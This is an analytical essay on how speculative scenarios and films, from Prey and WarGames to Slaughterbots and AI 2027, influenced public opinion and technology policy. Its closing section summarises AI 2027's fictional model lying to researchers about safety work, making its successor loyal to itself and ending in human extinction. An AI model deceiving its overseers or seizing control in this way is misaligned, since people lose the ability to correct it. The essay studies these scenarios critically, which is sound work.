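*Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004) reports the first national survey of American opinion on the subject, a telephone poll of 1,536 adults. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The Washington Times (2004) reported that 80% were not worried about it, about 70% were somewhat or very hopeful, and 40% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. When people had to choose the most important risk to avoid, they most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, and few chose self-copying robots.

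Awareness was also low in Britain. Research for the academies found that 29% of people recognised the word "nanotechnology", and those who did were generally positive about it.

*Prey* and the publicity around it had evidently not caused a general panic. But a national average can't rule out an effect on the novel's readers, who were a small minority. The question about risks was also a forced choice, so it doesn't show how worried people were about robots.

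People's opinions may also change quickly when they know little about a subject. Those who said they knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favourably, and some observers expected support to grow as the rest of the public learned more. This idea is called the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, a study of about 1,850 Americans. They randomly assigned some participants to read balanced information about possible benefits and risks, and gave the others none.

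Reading the information divided people by their values. Among those who had not read it, about 61% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, both among people with pro-commerce, individualist values and among people with egalitarian, communitarian values. Among those who had read it, the researchers estimated the figure at 86% for the first group and 23% for the second. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) explains the earlier polls by noting that people with pro-commerce values were more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology. They had probably learned about it because they liked technology, rather than coming to like it by learning about it.

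The same research suggests why a story could matter even when few people know the subject. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reported that about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an immediate opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. They relied on a quick emotional reaction, which a frightening image might influence. But the participants read factual information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a novel like *Prey* would divide people in the same way or frighten all of them.

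Telling people plainly about nanotechnology's risks does not seem to have alarmed them. NC State conducted a 2010 survey with Arizona State University on using nanotechnology for medicine and for enhancing the human body. NC State reported that hearing about risks as well as benefits raised support among people who had already heard of nanotechnology and lowered it only slightly among those who hadn't.

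### The fear of public fear

The sociologist of technology Arie Rip thought that nanotechnologists feared the public more than the public feared nanotechnology, and called their fear "nanophobia-phobia". *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006) treats it as one of several folk theories, which are generalisations that people in a field share and act on without testing. Another folk theory, based mainly on the single case of GM food, was that public reactions to a new technology go from "wow" to "yuck".

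In the Soft Machines post *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, the physicist Richard Jones wrote that Rip's best example was the widespread fear among insiders that a film of *Prey* would cause a major backlash. Fox had bought the film rights before the novel came out. Two years later, the Soft Machines post *What happened to Prey* described the earlier expectation that "mobs of anxious citizens" would pour out of cinemas, and noted that there had been no news since of the film, which was never released.

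A real scare came closer to testing the theory in March 2006, when about 100 people in Germany had breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew the spray, and investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles. Newspapers in several countries covered the story, but no general rejection of nanotechnology followed. When 363 nanotechnology scientists and 1,015 other American adults answered identical questions in 2007, the scientists were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems.

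Rip's diagnosis is convincing for nanotechnology. The officials were wrong to treat one precedent as a general pattern, but their fear had some basis in 2003. They had seen European optimism about biotechnology fall during the 1990s. Survey respondents' calm about a technology most of them have never heard of is also weak evidence of how they will react once it is in their food.

This fear still affected policy. The historian Patrick McCray says the bad publicity came at a dreadful time for American science managers, who were trying to get a national nanotechnology programme written into law. In *Let Us Prey*, McCray (2013) says they calmed some of the controversy by supporting more research. Physics Today's *Scholars probe nanotechnology's promise and its potential problems* (June 2004) reported that policymakers were promoting work on ethical and social questions both to anticipate pitfalls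 and to "head off a publicity fiasco". The scenario that most influenced these officials may therefore have been a public backlash rather than runaway machines.

### Anticipatory governance in practice

The law that Congress passed in November 2003 contains traces of both fears. It called for an expert study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, and for public discussion through means such as citizens' panels. American officials already had a precedent for funding research on a technology's social effects, because the Human Genome Project had done so since 1990, but *Prey* and the publicity probably made the case for such research more urgent. Mody (2008) notes in *The larger world of nano* that the study of nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social issues barely existed before 2003 but had its own journal and professional society five years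 later.

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, paid for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which opened in 2005 under the political scientist David Guston. He and his colleagues developed the idea of anticipatory governance. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines three activities:

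- Foresight means exploring several plausible futures. The centre's researchers wrote short descriptions of invented products, such as a device that detects disease before symptoms appear, and asked scientists to check that they were technically plausible before other people discussed them.
- Engagement means involving the public before companies and governments have made the main decisions.
- Integration means bringing social scientists and natural scientists together during research. In a project led by Erik Fisher, graduate students from the social sciences and humanities spent weeks in laboratories asking researchers about the choices they were making.

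The centre's largest engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which considered using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Seventy-four people took part at six places around the United States. They read background material, met in person for a weekend, questioned experts and each other in online sessions, and then met again to write recommendations. The organisers surveyed them before and after the forum.

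Before the forum, 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks. Afterwards this fell to 66%, a change of roughly 12 people. Participants also knew more about the subject by the end. This is reasonable evidence that a month of reading and discussion can make people more cautious about a technology they know little about. The results don't show that participants' foresight improved, because nobody knows whether the earlier or later view was more accurate, and the questionnaires did not test whether people could now identify more possible developments. The questionnaires also couldn't show whether the forum changed any decision by a government department or laboratory.

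Integration comes closer to changing decisions because it involves people while they are making those decisions. Some scientists in Fisher's project changed their laboratory practices, such as how they handled materials or waste. These changes were modest, and the scientists might have made some of them anyway.

Governments now use the term "anticipatory governance" more narrowly. In the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021), it means building strategic foresight into all parts of government, from policy analysis to decision-making. A ministry could do this without talking to a citizens' panel or visiting a laboratory, and so leave out much of what Guston meant by the term.

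### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The citizens' forum dealt with human enhancement, the subject that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann had used to attack this style of thinking a year earlier. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to arguments that begin with an "if" about a merely possible technology and continue with a "then" about what needs attention now. Such arguments make the technology seem to be on its way.

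One of Nordmann's examples concerns research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Some advocates go on to claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. That claim holds only if the research is likely to succeed and doubting it would lead to deaths. Nordmann calls leaving out these two premises "foreshortening the conditional".

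Nordmann describes several ways in which people make the missing step seem unnecessary. One is to extend a trend. According to the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and a similar rate of progress might bring them close to the speed of speech by 2020. Another is to present a radical technology as more of the same. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had described farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann replies that plumbing makes the world easier for people with ordinary bodies but does not give them new bodies.

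A third way is to reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes Bostrom's 2006 argument that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thinks this treats the lack of proof that something is impossible as enough reason to take it seriously. He contrasts it with global warming, where people established that the trend was real before discussing what to do.

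He then argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies around them. His main example is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can relieve tremors or severe depression. It was already affecting patients' moods as well as their movements while ethicists were discussing machines that read thoughts. Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe later made a similar argument, that such warnings draw attention away from present harms.

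Nordmann also argues that people have no sound basis for judging a future in which humans have been transformed. They would have to assume that human nature never changes or impose their own values on people who may not share them. This is the weakest part of his case, because governments that decide where to bury nuclear waste also act for people whose values they can't know, and few people would say this makes the decision meaningless.

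He objects to people presenting stories about enhancement as foresight, but he does not want to ban speculation. Philosophers have long used wild scenarios, such as a brain kept alive in a vat, to work out what they think about knowledge or human nature, and he considers stories about enhancement excellent for this purpose. Such scenarios work because readers stop asking whether they are likely.

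Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, applied the argument to nanoethics as a whole. In 2003 three ethicists in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind the science. Six years later the field had produced more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought too many of them concerned remote possibilities. Ethicists had paid relatively little attention to monitoring patients from a distance, for example, though it was likely to change how people deal with their doctors. Nordmann and Rip suspected that speculative ethics also served as advertising, because a philosopher who worries about the power of a technology makes it seem more powerful. They wanted ethicists to check how credible the promises were and to discuss particular technologies one at a time.

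Nordmann and Rip gave good examples of neglected subjects, but did not show that speculation had caused the neglect. Interest in remote futures may have brought money and people into a field that had hardly existed before. American federal funding for research on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology also roughly doubled between 2005 and 2009, from about $35 million to $75 million. This suggests that a society can discuss speculative technologies such as thought-reading machines and still study the risks of nanoparticles. It does not refute Nordmann and Rip, however, because they were writing mainly about ethicists, and toxicologists have separate budgets.

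### Where the replies succeed

Fritz Allhoff and three fellow editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics argued that advanced nanotechnology deserved early attention even if it was a remote possibility, because its effects could be very disruptive. They thought raising a few irrelevant concerns would do less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this argument ignores opportunity costs, meaning what else people could have done with the same time.

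Both sides are partly right, as a simple calculation shows. The value of thinking about a danger now is roughly

probability × size of the loss × share of the loss that thinking now would prevent

Suppose a remote catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 10,000 units, while a present harm is certain to cause a loss of 10. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100, ten times as large. But if thinking about the catastrophe now would reduce its expected loss by only 0.1%, that effort would save 0.1 units. If the same effort would prevent 10% of the present harm, it would save 1 unit, so the present harm should come first. If early work could instead reduce the expected loss from the catastrophe by 5%, it would save 5 units, and the catastrophe should come first.

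Allhoff and his co-editors' reply holds where people can do something useful in advance, such as designing a safeguard that would be hard to add later. But Nordmann is right about technologies so poorly understood that almost any preparation would be for the wrong thing. For example, a detailed law against grey goo in 1986 would have regulated a kind of machine that its inventor later decided was unnecessary.

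Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, noted that if Nordmann and Rip's diagnosis was correct, large parts of nanoethics were misguided. He accepted that applied ethics needs fairly solid knowledge of a technology to guide decisions about it. But he argued for a separate activity, explorative philosophy, which would clarify concepts, identify the assumptions behind visions of the future and find out what people want, without prescribing what to do about technology that may never exist. He also pointed out that such visions already affect research funding and public debate, so they are worth examining now.

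This is a good defence of scenarios whose users understand them as exploration, and Nordmann hardly disagrees with it. He recommends assessing visions in much the same way and cites Grunwald's work on how to do so. But exploration is hard to keep separate from prediction once a scenario spreads beyond academic discussion. Drexler's worst case was an aid to thinking about risks, and within twenty years newspapers were reporting it as something Prince Charles feared.

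Guston defends anticipation by distinguishing it from prediction. He describes it as practising a capacity in advance, so the exercise can be worthwhile even if the future it depicts never arrives. This would justify the imaginary disease detector if scientists who discussed it became better at noticing the effects of their real work. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing those scientists with similar ones who spent the same time discussing an existing product. The questionnaires from the citizens' forum don't test this. Nordmann later objected that preparing for imagined futures can give people an illusion of control, and that institutions cope better with surprises if they learn quickly and take little for granted.

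Some of the futures that Nordmann called incredible now seem more credible. AI has advanced so far that Bostrom's advice to consider human-level AI before 2050 now looks prudent. Brain implants have also come closer to raising the privacy problem that Nordmann thought premature. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and tested a mental password to keep private thoughts from being decoded by accident. The workshop had extended a real trend, though its date of 2020 was too early.

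Nordmann can reply that waiting would have done little harm. Colorado and California passed laws protecting brain data in 2024, when the devices existed and legislators could see what they did. It is hard to tell whether the debates of 2006 helped. Waiting was fairly safe here because the implants developed slowly and only a few dozen people had them. It would be a worse policy for a technology that spreads to millions of users within months, or whose first serious failure nobody could reverse.

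## Films and concept videos in security policy

Ronald Reagan asked his advisers whether the film *WarGames* could come true, fifteen years before President Clinton asked the same about the thriller *The Cobra Event*. In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased video games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. Officers mistake the simulated Soviet attack for a real one, and the computer then tries to launch American missiles by itself.

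### Reagan's question

TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* dates Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* to 4 June 1983, at Camp David. Four days later he met with cabinet members and members of Congress at the White House. According to MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and, when nobody had, described the plot in detail.

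According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". A series of memos and studies followed, and 15 months after his question Reagan signed a classified order on computer security, National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting sensitive government computer systems.

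New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls Reagan's response to *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. The evidence is unusually good. Reagan asked a question about the film within days of seeing it, a named official answered, and the paperwork led to an order. But New America and TWZ both take the story from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so their accounts do little to corroborate his.

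Specialists had been working on computer security for years. In 1970 a Pentagon panel led by Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, warned that computers shared by many users could not reliably keep secrets. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter issued a directive on protecting government communications, which NSDD-145 later replaced, and in 1981 the Pentagon set up a computer security centre at the NSA. Vessey could probably answer within a week because people in his department already knew the answer. The screenwriters had consulted Ware, who told them that a break-in like the one in their story was possible, so the film in effect gave Reagan a warning that the Pentagon had received 13 years earlier.

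Other events also contributed to the policy. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Without the film, an order on computer security would probably still have come, but perhaps later and with less attention from the president. Reagan asked only about the break-in in the film, and NSDD-145 did not address the film's other danger, a machine that officers have trusted with the decision to launch.

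### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who watched it with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Two days after the Associated Press published Reed's comment, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign his executive order on AI.

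Reed did not say that. He was describing how worried Biden was, and he allowed that the president had been worried already. The dates also count against the film's influence. It reached cinemas in July 2023, but *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes Reed developing the administration's AI strategy that spring, and Biden was discussing the subject with campaigners in San Francisco in June.

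Boak and O'Brien give a better explanation for at least one part of the order. They report that Biden made labelling AI-generated content a priority because of the possibility of fake images and sounds. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from a three-second recording. The Entity also imitates a voice in the film, so the film may have reinforced this concern.

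### *Slaughterbots* as an argument

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made *Slaughterbots* to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible* were made to sell cinema tickets. It worked with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a film company. They released the film on YouTube on 12 November 2017, the day before governments began a week of talks on these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, showed it at an event there during the talks.

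*‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver, 2017) compares the film, which lasts less than eight minutes, to an episode of *Black Mirror*. The film opens like a phone launch, with a chief executive on stage explaining that the tiny drone flying around him has cameras and recognises faces, as phones do. According to Longreads, the drone, which carries three grams of explosive and fits in the palm of a hand, then finds a mannequin and dives at it. There is a sound like a gunshot, and a small hole appears in the mannequin's forehead. The executive then shows an aircraft releasing a swarm of the drones and says that a $25 million order buys enough to kill half a city.

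The film then cuts to news that drones have attacked the US Capitol and killed senators from only one party. A mother talks to her son, a student who is politically active online, shortly before drones break into his university and hunt down particular students. Nobody knows who sent them. The executive reappears and explains that his customers can use data to find people with dangerous ideas. At the end, Russell tells the camera that the film shows what happens when people combine and shrink technologies that already exist. He says that letting machines choose to kill people would be disastrous for security and freedom, and that there is still time to prevent it.

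The film's argument has four steps: the weapon is feasible, companies will mass-produce it, killers will get hold of it, and a ban could stop them. The launch scene supports the first step well, because viewers already own devices with most of the parts. The film skips the third step by cutting from the stage to the news report, so the audience never sees how the drones got from an arms company to unknown attackers, or what police and armies did in the meantime. Nordmann had criticized arguments about human enhancement for missing steps of this kind.

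The opening scene also parodies a kind of film that companies make in earnest. In December 2013 Amazon released a video of a small drone that collects a parcel from a warehouse, flies across open country and leaves it outside a house. Amazon had a working prototype but no delivery service. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told *60 Minutes*, "I know this looks like science fiction. It's not." Russell made much the same claim about his drones four years later.

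Amazon's video shows no crashes, annoyed neighbours or drones carrying bombs, much as Google's Glass video shows no bystanders wondering whether they are being filmed. *Slaughterbots* shows no rescue services or working defences. Amazon wanted American regulators to allow delivery drones, while Russell wanted governments to prohibit a class of drones before anyone sold them. Amazon's film can't be credited with the rules the company wanted either, because Congress had told regulators in 2012 to make room for civilian drones. Optimistic scenarios can also be as wrong about timing as frightening ones. Bezos had suggested that deliveries might start in four or five years, but Amazon did not begin regular deliveries in the United States until late 2022.

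### Scharre's objections and the makers' reply

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Six weeks after *Slaughterbots* came out, he noted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film had more than two million views and had prompted dozens of news stories. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote, but he thought it failed as an argument for a ban.

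Scharre agreed that the technology was within reach. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four other assumptions he objected to, which he called anything from questionable to "completely fanciful":

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
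- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He was most scornful of the second. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would not keep crude autonomous weapons from terrorists, because anyone can buy a hobby drone and the necessary software is widely available.

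Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018. They argued mainly that a weapon that needs no human operator lets a few people launch as many as they can obtain, so an attacker would not need a large, disciplined organisation to kill on a large scale. This is a strong answer to Scharre's fourth objection. They accepted that terrorists could probably build a few crude weapons regardless of the law. But they thought a few would give terrorists little advantage over existing methods, and that the real danger would come from industrial production, which a treaty could restrain.

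They were less convincing on defences. In the film, the executive promises that drones working as a team can get into buildings, which suggests that chicken wire over a window might not be enough. But a fictional sales pitch is not evidence, and armies had little experience of stopping swarms in 2018, so neither side could show how well a defence would work.

The makers also explained that they chose a film because they had concluded that academic argument was not enough. They had spent years giving talks and organising open letters, yet they had heard senior defence officials dismiss the risk because experts did not expect anything like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The makers hoped to replace the wrong picture officials had got from fiction with a better one. They cited *The Day After* as a film that had directly affected policy, although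 surveys had found little change in American views after its broadcast.

In a second article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018; excerpted in CNAS, 2018) said the remaining disagreement was as much about politics and how institutions react as about engineering. He described recent attacks by armed groups, including one that used 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually swarms, but did not think these groups' attacks would amount to mass destruction.

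Events have supported parts of each side's case. Drones soon entered mass production. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million of them. It also quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that once soldiers set the target, some newer weapons "do the rest". However, Russia and Ukraine built most of their drones to fight each other's armies, and as of 2025 people still steered most of them.

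The evidence on defences is mixed. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test in the Utah desert of a drone that hunts other drones. Both armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads, a defence similar to Scharre's chicken wire, but drones have remained among the deadliest weapons of the war. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's oil output. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility. If their claim was true, an armed group had carried out a large, coordinated attack, as the film's makers had feared. But the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, the drones were probably not fully autonomous, and the targets were oil facilities rather than crowds.

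The makers later overstated how far events had caught up with their film. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* that "Slaughterbots are now here," citing a UN report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020. The UN experts wrote that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself. The Kargu-2 also weighs several kilograms, so it is very different from a device that hides in a crowd and picks out faces.

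### Why campaigners kept their distance from *Terminator*

Science fiction caused trouble for opponents of autonomous weapons long before *Slaughterbots*. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at length and attended its main events. Many scholars had claimed that popular culture shapes world politics, but few had watched people make policy to see how.

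Carpenter had already described some of her observations in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Journalists were using *Terminator* references in reports on military robots by 2007. When a group of worried scientists then asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused, partly because they feared looking as if they had taken their concerns from Hollywood. If Carpenter is right, films about killer robots helped delay the organisations' campaign against such weapons, which they did not launch until 2013.

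The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used science fiction selectively. Campaigners put "killer robots" in the name because the public would understand it and because critics were going to bring up the films anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, advised mentioning science fiction early to get it out of the way. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. But in reports and meetings with governments, campaigners used legal language, such as "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

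At the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *Terminator* or *RoboCop* from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to make their opponents look hysterical. One expert opened his presentation with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead.

Carpenter's 2014 article defended the campaign against its critics, and campaigners have an interest in describing their methods as sober. But they sometimes invoked science fiction themselves. Her 2016 study cites two pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Still, Carpenter observed the Geneva meeting first-hand, and her observations fit her surveys, in which the "killer robots" label made little difference to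 public opposition.

This history helps to explain the style of *Slaughterbots*. The film has no humanoid robots, and its drones do exactly what people tell them to. But that choice moved attention away from the danger many campaigners stressed most, that machines would kill the wrong people. Fortune (2022) gives the example of software that correctly recognises an enemy tank but doesn't understand that it is parked next to a kindergarten. The drones in the film never make a mistake like that. A viewer could come away worried about assassins and terrorists, and give little thought to an ordinary army using a weapon that works badly.

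The film's product launch also suggests that autonomous weapons will arrive all at once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares them to self-driving cars, which gain one automatic feature at a time. Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it’s time to worry* quotes Wareham similarly saying that conventional weapons with some autonomy are "beginning to sneak in". A film about gradual improvements in targeting would have been more accurate but would probably have had far fewer than two million views.

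### From the Geneva screening to the 2026 agreement

The diplomats in Geneva had reason to want a clear picture of the weapons they were discussing. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, point out that "autonomous weapons" can mean drones, robot soldiers and even computer viruses, and argue that people fill such gaps in meaning with their imaginations. *Slaughterbots* gave the diplomats a specific weapon to picture. Weber, in *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary*, thinks it may be one of the most influential images of drones so far. But influencing how people picture a weapon doesn't necessarily change what governments agree to do about it.

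*Slaughterbots* did not produce quick results. The November 2017 meeting on autonomous weapons ended inconclusively. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In 2019 they adopted non-binding principles. The Future of Life Institute (2021) released a sequel before another conference in December 2021, backed the Red Cross's call for a new treaty, and asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition. That conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty either.

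On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

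The film came out four years after the discussions began and nine years before this agreement, so it did not start the campaign or the talks. Between the film and the agreement, the Red Cross called for a treaty, large majorities in the UN General Assembly voted for action, and the same campaigners kept lobbying governments, with and without the film. The war in Ukraine also showed every defence ministry what cheap drones could do, and it gave delegates far more footage of drones killing people than the Future of Life Institute could stage. Any of these could explain why more governments wanted rules by 2026.

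The film may have helped by attracting supporters or by persuading some diplomats that the weapons were not decades away. To find out, researchers could compare delegations' instructions and speeches from before and after the 2017 screening, and ask diplomats who changed their position what persuaded them. They would also have to explain why the film took so long to work, since the United States and Russia, among others, resisted a binding treaty in 2017 and those two still did in 2026.

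## Three AI scenarios that reached governments and markets, 2025 and 2026

Three recent AI scenarios reached powerful people largely because many people shared them online, whereas campaigners had to bring the earlier *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva. The US vice president read one about a race to build superhuman AI, commentators linked another to a fall in share prices, and members of the European Parliament read a third about Europe's decline.

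The three scenarios came from groups that worked in different ways and wanted different things from their readers, but Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* treats them as one harmful trend. Its writer, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, argues that people who write such stories choose an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, and that readers take the result as a prediction whatever the authors tell them.

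### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to do AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up work on better training methods by 50%. By January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so its government pools the leading companies' research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

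Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model has lied to them about safety research and is making its successor loyal to itself rather than to people. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the "race" ending, the company continues and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to models that people can understand and still stays ahead of China, but a few people end up controlling the technology. *AI 2027* presents this as the more hopeful ending, although *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two outcomes as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

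Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They say they worked forwards, not backwards as Gizmodo describes. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the disastrous ending first and added the other branch to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point.

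They also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Separate research papers explain their forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and what goals it might have. Most speculative scenarios receive far less preparation, but this work doesn't make the plot probable. Players start from the organisers' assumptions, and people who comment on a draft don't necessarily agree with it.

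"AI 2027" expresses more uncertainty than its title suggests. It says the improvements it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between about ten weeks and five years. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely single year is 2027, but the chance that human-level AI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Someone who saw only the title would probably miss this difference.

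The authors said that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", invited people to disagree with it, and planned to give prizes for the best alternatives.

### What Vice President Vance said

More than a million people read AI 2027 in its first few weeks, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. The most prominent reader was Vice President JD Vance, who discussed it in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) dates the episode to 21 May 2025.

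Vance told Douthat that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo about it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, partly because of the arms race. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China kept going, he feared, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved" to Chinese AI.

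Some people who worry about losing control of AI were encouraged by this answer, since a vice president was willing to discuss a pause at all. Others were not, because he treated a pause mainly as something that would help China.

Vance's earlier statements give the optimists some support. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told an international AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. His later answer, "I don't know", was more open than that. But Douthat brought up the pause, and politicians often say they don't know when a journalist asks an awkward hypothetical question. Policy did not visibly change either. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan under the title "Winning the Race".

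Critics make the stronger charge that *AI 2027* helps create the race it describes. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* describe it and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series about superhuman AI, as scenarios that "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is a fiction that makes itself come true. An American official who reads that China will pool its research and steal American models may decide to hurry, and Chinese officials who see the Americans hurrying may do the same.

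Readers can take the plot as a case for or against racing China. In the "race" ending, fear of China leads directly to human extinction, which is a clear warning against racing. But in the "slowdown" ending, the United States takes more care and still wins, which can reassure someone who already wants to beat China. The summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) describes the race as the story's "hinge" and explains that neither country can stop without handing victory to the other. A busy official could easily remember that point and forget the ending.

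*AI 2027* can't have started the AI race between the United States and China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and American officials had treated China as their main technological rival for years before that. The scenario more plausibly gave people who already believed in a race a reason to think about what might go wrong for the winner. Evidence that it did more would have to come from inside the government, such as a request from Vance's office for options on pausing AI, or a memo that cited the fictional theft of OpenBrain's model as a reason to speed up.

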